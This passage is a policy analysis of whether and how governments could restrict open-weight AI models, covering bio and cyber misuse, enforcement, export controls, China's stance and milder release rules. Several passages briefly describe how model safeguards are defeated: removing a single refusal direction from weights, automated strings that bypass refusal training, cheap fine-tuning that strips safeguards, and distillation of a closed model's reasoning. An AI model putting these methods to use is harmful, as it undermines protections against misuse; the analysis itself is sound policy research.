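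Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and getting them to most of the world took much longer. An outbreak that starts with 100 people reaches a billion after about 23 doublings, which takes roughly eleven months if it doubles every two weeks and about five if it doubles every week. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid contact and become immune, but a fast one could still do most of its damage before vaccines arrived, even if AI had designed them on the first day.

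*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the difference to the fact that software can be rewritten, while human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". The post starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source and warns that people easily become too frightened of terrorists. Its greater concern is that a state such as North Korea might become able to kill billions.

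Defenders can also act before vaccines are ready. Transformer recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, where manufacturers check whether a requested sequence resembles a known danger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei proposed in an earlier essay assume that attackers do not have the weights, but screening does not depend on keeping the weights from them. Screening is weaker when a manufacturer does not take part or when a new sequence resembles no known danger.

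Surveillance, such as testing sewage and hospital samples for unfamiliar viruses, gives defenders more time to respond. Detecting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 means detecting it between six and seven doublings earlier, or about three months if cases double every two weeks. That time is valuable for tracing contacts and distributing masks, but it does not cover the whole wait for vaccines.

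The other reply is that making a weapon is hard. NTIA thought producing a weapon was harder than designing one, and the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial gained no significant benefit from AI. Amodei's argument concerns more capable models, so these findings are better evidence about when the danger might arrive than about whether it will. Testing before release can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how fast factories and health services would respond.

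Wide access to open weights also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Relatively few organisations can develop and produce a vaccine, and a provider could vet most of them for access to a closed model. Closed models do hinder honest researchers when they refuse their questions, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But attackers could benefit from the same leniency, and more vaccine designs would not help much if manufacturing is the slow step.

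### Defending targets nobody has listed

If there are too many misuse targets for testers to list, no central programme can protect them all. The partners who received Mythos Preview searched critical software for flaws, and OpenAI says more than 30 open-source projects have joined its repair programme. Starting with widely used software makes sense because one repair to PHP can protect millions of sites. But nobody would have listed the xkcd wiki as critical infrastructure, and nobody outside a hospital lists the booking system it built for itself.

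Wide access to open models can help defenders because the owner of a system usually knows it exists. Thousands of owners examining their own software can cover far more than any central team. Whether they are safer as a result depends on how many examine their software before attackers target them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers can break into 10% of small organisations today. A newly published model raises this to 60% among those that do not use it to find and repair their own flaws, and to zero among those that do. If a share d of organisations use it in time, attackers can break into

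60% × (1 − d)

of all organisations. This is below the original 10% only if d is more than about 83%. If the model raised the attackers' reach to just 20%, half the organisations would have to use it.

If owners could do the same work with a monitored closed model, every owner who did so would reduce the total, and attackers would gain much less. In this example, Saxe's preferred policy would then be better than open release, as long as attackers do not already have an equally good open-weight model. This conclusion also assumes that the closed model will help owners when asked, which did not happen for Hugging Face in July.

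Some targets have no one looking after them. John Gallagher, whose company sells security for internet-connected devices, argues in SecureWorld's *Alert* that the worst damage from cheap open-weight hacking tools will occur outside traditional computer systems. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the concern is reasonable. An attacker can scan the internet for a forgotten security camera, while the people who installed it may not remember to update it, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates.

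## Whether a ban could be enforced

Even if a stronger open-weight model would help attackers more than defenders, banning it helps only if attackers then can't get it or a similar model. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends largely on which stage of a model's life the rule covers, because different people handle the model at each stage.

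| Where the rule applies | Whom it binds | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Companies with enough computing power to train a leading model | Developers abroad; people who fine-tune a model that is already public |
| Publication | Developers subject to the country's law | Developers abroad; thieves and leakers |
| Hosting | Model libraries and cloud companies | Private copies, file-sharing networks, hosts abroad |
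| Business use | Companies and agencies that obey the law | Criminals and foreign states |
| Chips | Chipmakers, exporters and data centres | Smugglers; owners of chips already sold; buyers of rival chips |

A rule on publication is the most direct, since publication is a single decision by a known company and regulators can forbid it in advance. A rule on training would apply to the same few companies earlier. It could allow the training but require anyone who uses more than a certain amount of computing to get approval before publishing the model. But neither rule covers later fine-tuning, which can take only a few hours on one chip.

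Hosting is the last point at which a government can do much to enforce a ban. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people would have trouble getting a forbidden model, because most would need a platform such as Hugging Face or rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This is a fair point about the largest models, which don't fit on a home computer. However, a cloud company usually doesn't know what its customers run. It could recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even a slight change to the weights changes the fingerprint.

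### Businesses, criminals and other countries

A ban on business use relies on audits, contracts and the fear of fines, which influence a bank but have little effect on a ransomware gang. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects a US ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights.

MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law, and the bans still reduce harm. Child sexual abuse material is the closer comparison, because AI models are also files that anyone can copy, whereas each criminal has to obtain a physical gun. Removing a model from the main hosting sites would still deter casual misusers, who may account for many of the cheap and persistent attacks of autumn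 2026. This argument supports a ban on hosting much more strongly than a ban on business use.

A ban also needs a workable definition of which models it covers. J. P. Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council asks how a US ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, an American start-up that improves one, or a modified version hosted in Europe. These cases are common. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone.

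The larger gap is that a national ban doesn't bind developers in other countries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A US ban in 2026 would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but attackers everywhere could still have downloaded the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese ban would currently do more to limit what attackers can get, although American and European developers could partly replace the missing models.

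### What US officials considered

American officials concentrated on Chinese companies. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and many others to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. It had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to a trade researcher quoted by Malay Mail (2026).

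The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes a plan to use regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security warnings, rather than an outright ban, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

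Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other measures that officials suggested, including emergency economic powers, a ban on use in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from intelligence agencies. It calls one idea, applying export controls to what American companies buy or use from abroad, "puzzling".

In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. By mid-October it had not done so, and businesses could still use Chinese models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* by Zhou (2026). Congress was considering two narrower measures, neither of which had become law. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten named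 companies, and any models substantially derived from them, out of the Defense Department.

These measures concern what Americans buy and use, so they would not keep any model from criminals. The administration's voluntary safety reviews do look for dangerous abilities, but they apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying led by Nvidia, and notes the odd result that Meta could avoid a review of its next Muse Spark model by publishing the weights.

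### What export controls can reach

Export law has mostly dealt with things that cross a border, such as machines, documents and files. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that this was because nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights, and cite Chinese legal scholars who have noticed this gap.

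The government was able to act quickly against closed models, though. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad, since the weights stay where they are.

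Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Publication is an obvious one. The government could treat the first upload as an export and require a licence for it, which would bind American developers before they lose control of the weights. A licence requirement applied after publication would mainly restrict people who don't intend to misuse the model.

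Chips are the other main candidate, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

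Chip controls seem to hinder training somewhat. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has 5% as much computing power as America and is about two years behind as a result. But the shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their models, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can release the weights and let others run the model. Chip controls may therefore delay the next Chinese model while making its developer more likely to publish it.

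They do even less about models that are already public. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that releasing a model's weights changes little because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale. But attackers can rent that hardware, and each successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost only about $42.

### Whether weights are protected speech

Requiring a licence to publish model weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

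The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights draws on disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government used export controls to restrict the publication of encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Protection is harder to justify for weights than for source code, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. A court might therefore regard them as part of a machine, although researchers do study weights and publish what they find.

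Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, however the courts rule. American courts have usually required systems that license publication to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and have expected the government to justify a refusal. A rule with these protections could probably still block the release of a model that had failed a specific test of whether it helps with biological weapons.

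A refusal based only on the coverage premise would be much harder to defend. The government would be arguing that it may forbid publication because nobody can prove the model safe, which puts the burden of proof on the speaker. If weights are speech, the broadest argument for restriction is therefore also the hardest to defend in court. This affects American developers most, since the First Amendment does not prevent China from restricting its own companies.

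### China's unsettled policy

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Many people took this as a promise that Chinese models would stay open.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks others have misread Xi's speech. Its phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Xi's next point was to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended with a call to guard against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. It can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it must have judged that the risks of the models released so far were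 acceptable.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already monitors the internet closely. A serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese model might change it, or a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen. Officials may also expect such problems to appear first with American models, which would give them roughly six months to react. Even then, they might prefer other measures, such as filtering the training data.

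In August, Webster asked whether officials would allow the release of a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In November, they let Moonshot publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is roughly that good. Hacking ability at that level has evidently not been enough to trigger a ban, although Moonshot's partial cuts may have reassured officials.

There are signs that China may restrict access to its models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. At a roundtable in May, Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed a three-tier scheme that would keep the most sensitive models from public release. Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account run by state television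 was explaining the idea to a general audience. They also report that another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, which would include any model that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

Chinese companies are also adding their own checks. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. This is a marginal-risk test, which measures the risk a model adds to what is already available, so it could grow more permissive each time a competitor releases a model.

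Another developer, MiniMax, found that its new M4 model could break published cryptographic schemes with no known breaks and could attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible. Still, it counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will publish everything they can build.

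### Theft, leaks and distillation

Even if every government banned the publication of weights, the abilities of closed models could still spread, for example through theft of the weights. A state that stole them would probably keep them for its own use, which is dangerous but would not give every criminal access. If an insider posted them online, the effect would be the same as an official release. This happened in 2023, when the first version of Meta's Llama appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. A leak becomes more likely as a developer trusts more people with the weights themselves.

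Through distillation, a developer can copy some of a stronger closed model's skill without having its weights. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The new model lacks the filters and monitoring around the original. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download part of the closed model's ability.

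Closed developers can make it harder to extract their models' reasoning. Zhou describes measures that Anthropic announced in October. The company limited users' ability to edit past conversations, which some had used to extract the model's reasoning, deployed a system to detect bulk collection, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says the amount of reasoning others could extract fell by 90% to 99%. At those rates, the same operation would need 10 to 100 times as long to collect as much reasoning, unless it opened more accounts or turned to a less protected provider. Because operations could switch providers, Anthropic has asked other companies to adopt similar defences.

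How much blocking distillation would slow open-weight developers depends on how much they rely on it. Moonshot denies having distilled Kimi K3 from other models. Nathan Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much, and Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because it goes against the interest of his employer, which would gain from tighter controls. If they are right, blocking distillation will delay Chinese developers and raise their costs somewhat, but they will reach similar abilities through their own research.

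### How a leaky rule can still buy time

A broad rule would probably give defenders time even if it eventually failed. Very few organisations can train a leading model, and they are large, well known and dependent on data centres that are hard to hide. This would make the rule far easier to enforce than controls on guns or drugs, at least until cheaper training methods allow more developers to train such models.

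The effect of a ban depends mainly on how many of those organisations it misses. As an invented example, suppose ten developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability. A developer the ban doesn't cover has a 50% chance of publishing its model's weights in a given year. A developer it covers never publishes, but has a 3% chance each year of a theft or leak that makes the weights public. All these events are independent.

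| Developers bound by the rule | Chance that no such model is public after one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 7 of 10 | 10% |
| 9 of 10 | 38% |
| All 10 | 74% |

Extending a ban to the last developer helps far more than covering the first seven, so a purely national ban achieves little. Even a ban covering every developer would only delay public access to the weights, because they could still leak. If each developer had a 3% chance of a leak every year, the chance that all of them had kept their weights private after five years would be about 22%. If better security cut the yearly chance to 1%, it would be about 61%.

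These figures leave out differences in capability between developers. If the developers a rule doesn't cover are a year behind those it does, even a partial rule would delay the open release of a given capability by about a year. That would happen only if the rule covered the leading open-weight developers, most of which are currently in China.

### What an international rule would need

Biological weapons are the most promising subject for an agreement, because a pandemic would also harm the country whose company published the model. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* suggests that fear of open biological models could push otherwise hostile governments to cooperate, since they share the risk. Hacking is less promising, because governments routinely break into one another's computers and each may hope that a new tool will hurt its rivals more than itself.

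An agreement would first have to include every country with a developer near the frontier, which today means at least the United States, China and France. It would then have to define what nobody may publish. Huang's proposed list is a possible starting point, and would fit with the global safety tests that Amodei favours.

Governments would also have to trust the tests. Just Security proposes a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept. Transformer suggests a possible template, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board evaluates how new technologies affect the chemical weapons treaties. Inspectors would need to test models before release, probably on the developers' premises, because few companies would send unreleased weights to an agency that a rival government helps run.

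Verification would in one respect be easier than for most weapons, because a developer cannot secretly publish a model to the whole world the way a state can hide a laboratory. But by the time anyone detects a violation, nobody can reverse it, so penalties would have to be severe and certain enough to deter a first offence. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Pacific Forum describes it as badly under-resourced and says that past violations have gone unpunished.

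MacCarthy thinks the United States could gain leverage by requiring safety tests for any model sold there, foreign or domestic, open or closed. China already screens models before developers offer them to its public, though mainly for political content. Access to a large market is an incentive for companies that sell services around their models, but a much weaker one for those that give the weights away mostly for prestige.

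To give up open weights, countries without leading developers would also need a guarantee that no supplier or foreign government could cut off the closed models they used instead. A hospital or ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines cannot lose access because of a foreign government's decision, as users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did in June 2026. At a court roundtable in May, the Chinese scholar Gu Lingyun described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, and many governments outside China probably see them similarly. China is meanwhile offering these countries easier access to models through its new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July.

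## What restriction costs and whether milder rules would do

A ban that governments could enforce would still have drawbacks, which the fifth premise says are tolerable. How serious they are depends on the ban. A ban on all open weights would take every open model away from honest users. A ban above a capability level would leave them the weaker models, and a delay would only make them wait. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the benefits and risks of open models are often hard to quantify, so people tend to focus on the ones related to issues they already care about. Most of the benefits below are real, but hardly anyone has measured them.

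### Independent safety research

Researchers outside the large companies have learned a good deal from open weights. Thinking Machines lists three discoveries about refusal training that it says researchers made only because they could study open weights directly. An automated search can find strings of text that get past the training, refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity that anyone with the weights can remove, and the training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. These findings are also useful to developers of closed models, who use refusal training too.

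Closed models are also harder to study scientifically. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that a single service may use several language models, along with software that changes the question or the answer. An outsider who gets a strange result can't tell which part produced it, and may be unable to repeat the experiment once the provider updates the service. With the weights, a researcher can run the same model years later and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

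Much of this work could continue if a ban covered only models above a certain capability level, since many safety researchers apparently use small models anyway. But results from small models can be misleading about larger ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing a model's safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. Developers could also let vetted researchers examine the weights of closed models, as Thinking Machines proposes. That would preserve a large part of the benefit, though a company would then choose who gets to criticise its product.

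### Prices and competition

Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US businesses use through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an AI company with an interest in open weights.

Open models may hold prices down even for customers who never use them. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, borrows from the economics of contestable markets, in which a company with few rivals behaves competitively if its customers could easily switch. Dozens of firms run open-weight models for customers, generally charging less than a tenth as much per token as the leading closed models. Alderson admits that the theory assumes newcomers risk almost no money they can't recover, whereas developers who train a leading model risk a lot. The theory fits the hosting firms better,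 because they don't pay for the training. The argument is plausible, but Alderson offers no data on how closed developers set their prices.

Open models account for 20% of tokens used but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A token from an open model brings in about a sixth as much as one from a closed model. If all users of open models bought the same number of tokens from closed providers at the current average price, total spending would rise by roughly 20%. The real cost could be lower, because many users would choose a cheap closed model or use AI less. It could also be higher, because closed providers might raise their prices without competition from open models.

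The same figures suggest that some of the benefit may disappear even without a ban, because developers earn little from the weights they give away and may stop releasing them.

No one has established how much open-weight models add to the economy as a whole. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, acknowledges this and cites related estimates. One study valued open science at €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the European Union, and another estimated that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Greenblatt's calculation required a gain of only 0.1% to 1% of world output, but these estimates can't establish that open-weight models would provide it, because they measure other kinds of openness. The cost of restriction is only the difference between having the most capable models as downloads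 and having them as services.

### Privacy

People who download a model can keep their data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with the evidence of its break-in. For individuals, this privacy benefit comes almost entirely from small models. The Atlantic Council points out that phones and home computers run reduced versions of the largest models, often distilled from them. A ban on releasing models above a certain capability level would still allow these reduced versions, and developers could keep making them from larger models they kept private.

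Restriction would hurt the hospitals, banks and governments that have their own servers and need the strongest models for confidential work. There is little evidence on how many organisations this would affect.

### National independence

The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed foreign customers how suddenly they could lose access to a closed model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day, promising that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes all three as responses to the American decision. Because training a leading model takes much longer than a few days, these announcements are better evidence of what sellers thought customers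 wanted than of a change in what countries were building. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American closed ones, "at least on the margin".

China then gave the same customers a reason to worry about its own models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs. Foreigners could therefore still use such a model through an API even if they could no longer have their own copy. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written that month, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what this means for countries that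 want their own AI. He sees the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights.

Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks China is only making clear that it could stop the flow of open models. If it did, she expects start-ups and research institutions abroad to suffer even more than the Chinese AI industry. For now, Chinese companies are still releasing weights. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state media account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

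It is hard to say how many countries depend on open weights. A CNAS index lists 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers, examines the models behind these projects, which include Llama, Mistral, Qwen and some that governments built from scratch. The total also includes projects that only provide computers or data, so it doesn't show how many would fail without open weights.

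Most countries have few alternatives to open-weight models, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A country without such clusters can adapt someone else's model but can't train a comparable one.

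But free weights do not make a country independent. A second Lawfare article compares them to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* also warns that Europe would trade one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Depending on a supplier of weights is milder, though, since a ministry running Qwen would still have its copy if China stopped publishing new versions.

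Gomes goes further and argues that restriction may make people less safe. In this view, people without an approved way to use advanced AI will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes's evidence is indirect. In one survey, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools, and US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips. These cases show that people evade rules, but not that misuse increased as a result. An employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot also poses a very different problem from someone who wants to make a pathogen. Gomes accepts that monitored services with subsidised prices would keep more people within the rules.

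### Power in a few hands

The company that runs a closed model decides who may use it, for what purpose and at what price, and the company's government can overrule those decisions. This control matters more as people rely on AI for more of their work. Alexander writes that open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

The June 2026 restrictions are the best evidence so far for the fear that a company or state will use AI to dominate others, but they did not show this happening. Like the fear of misuse, this fear concerns future models, so it would be inconsistent to hold the two to different standards of proof.

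Open weights protect people well against losing access to a model, but less well against falling behind developers with better ones. Alexander notes that someone who has the weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory would. A company with a better private model and a hundred times as many chips would still have an enormous advantage over everyone who had downloaded last year's model. A ban on publishing weights would leave the strongest models with their developers and governments, and let officials decide which models the public may have.

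### Milder rules and their dependence on tests

These costs matter less if a milder rule would keep the risk acceptable. The test-first approach is one milder rule, and the coverage premise is mainly an objection to it. Other proposals vary widely in how much they rely on tests.

| Rule | What decides whether the weights come out | Reliance on capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tested thresholds | The model stays below a line of dangerous ability | Heavy |
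| Tiered release | The developer shows that it can manage the risks | Heavy, but a lack of evidence keeps the weights private |
| Intervention after a finding of danger | Developers publish unless the government finds unacceptable risk | Heavy, and a missed danger lets the model out |
| Limit on training compute | The amount of computing used | None |
| Staged release | Tests, and experience at each stage | Moderate |
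| Stronger outside defences | Developers publish while others prepare | Little |
| Controls built into chips | Approved hardware runs the model | None |

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed threshold rule. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai and published it in November 2026. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model in full. They release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and they suspend the release of a red one.

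To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, the worst it could do if someone trained it to cause harm, and how well society could withstand that harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society could withstand. The threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

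The framework does not specify how much lower. It leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The fourth consideration is also hard to apply, because a published model reaches every country at once, including those least able to cope. Z.ai, which publishes leading open-weight models, helped write the rules it would use to judge them.

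Tse and colleagues warn that common testing methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They recommend worst-case tests, repeated whenever the model or its tools change, and honest reporting of uncertainty. These measures help testers find abilities they would otherwise miss, but not dangers that nobody has thought of. The Wire China points out that a model that passes a badly chosen threshold spreads around the world.

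### Who bears the burden of proof

Two proposals could use the same tests but treat an untested danger in opposite ways. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers publish a model only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", so missing evidence counts against publication. If the coverage premise were true in its strongest form, no very capable model could meet this standard, and tiered release would amount to a ban on publishing models above a certain capability level.

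*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four levels of American policy intervention for biological risk. Three would apply only if the government concluded, for example after standardised tests, that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk. Until then, developers could go on publishing. This restricts developers less if open models turn out to be safe, but a danger that the tests missed would not trigger those three levels.

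A limit on training compute avoids the need for capability tests. Gomes explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This presumption brings extra duties but does not forbid publication, though a stricter law could use the same threshold. The threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, but many smaller models that people can run at home fall below it. A limit based on perplexity would have similar strengths and weaknesses.

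### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines would release a model gradually. A small group would use it first through an API, then the general public would do so under monitoring, and customers could fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The developer would publish the weights last, if at all. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Of the milder rules that involve testing, requiring a period of hosted access before the weights are released best addresses the problem that testers can't anticipate every danger. Thousands of users will try things that no tester listed, and a developer that monitors them can discover a danger while it can still close accounts or withdraw the model. Defenders also get time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit.

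But as with any trial run of a closed model, monitoring and filters will hide some of the misuse that would follow publication. The fine-tuning stage is also risky. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own API, costing less than $0.20, weakened the model's safeguards. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial reason to favor that stage. It also admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or halting the process. Those are the hardest decisions, especially the final decision to publish the weights, which is the only one that cannot be reversed.

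A developer could provide much of what people want from open models without publishing the weights. Customers could adapt the model, and vetted researchers could study its internals. But they would not have privacy from the provider or protection against being cut off, so a government worried about its independence would probably regard a staged release that never reached publication as a ban.

### Defences and chips

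Defences outside the model work even if tests of the model missed something. A repaired software flaw stays repaired whether the attacker uses an open-weight model, a stolen model or no model at all. Thinking Machines gives two examples of defences built on models that people could fine-tune. The winners of a US government contest in automated cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI turned its gpt-oss models into classifiers that check whether content breaks a given policy.

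Defenders also struggle to cover everything that needs protection. Stronger defences are an alternative to restriction only where they can be ready in time, and there is no agreed way to measure readiness.

Gomes prefers controls built into chips. One design, called FlexHEG, would put a processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure on each AI chip to check that its owner follows agreed rules. Gomes proposes three to begin with:

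- Chips keep a signed record of every large training run.
- The most capable models run only on verified machines, which prevents unauthorised copies.
- Chips report their status regularly, and those that fail to do so lose some of their abilities.

The amount of computing used would trigger the rules, so regulators would not need to know what a model can do. However, chips without these features will stay in use for years, and the scheme needs the cooperation of a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Today's secure environments mostly use ordinary processors. In tests that Gomes cites, AI chips ran the models about 12 times as fast.

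More basically, a model that runs only on verified machines isn't open-weight in the usual sense, since people can't run it wherever they like. Whoever verifies the machines could also slow down another country's computers, which is the kind of dependence Gomes wants to end. Gomes would have regional bodies such as the African Union do the verification, and that would help if chipmakers and the major powers agreed.

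### What a year's delay is worth

Delay is the mildest restriction on release, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows when it is worthwhile. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit a year for two years, after which the model is obsolete. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing the weights would do 200 units of harm no matter when it happened.

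| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 2 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| Never publish | No benefit and no harm | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the model is dangerous, publish only if it is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −10 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, never publish | No benefit and no harm | 0 |

Publishing now and never publishing are both worth nothing, but a delay that reveals the danger is worth 9 units. If the developer learns nothing during the delay, waiting gains nothing, because the best choice afterwards is to keep the weights private.

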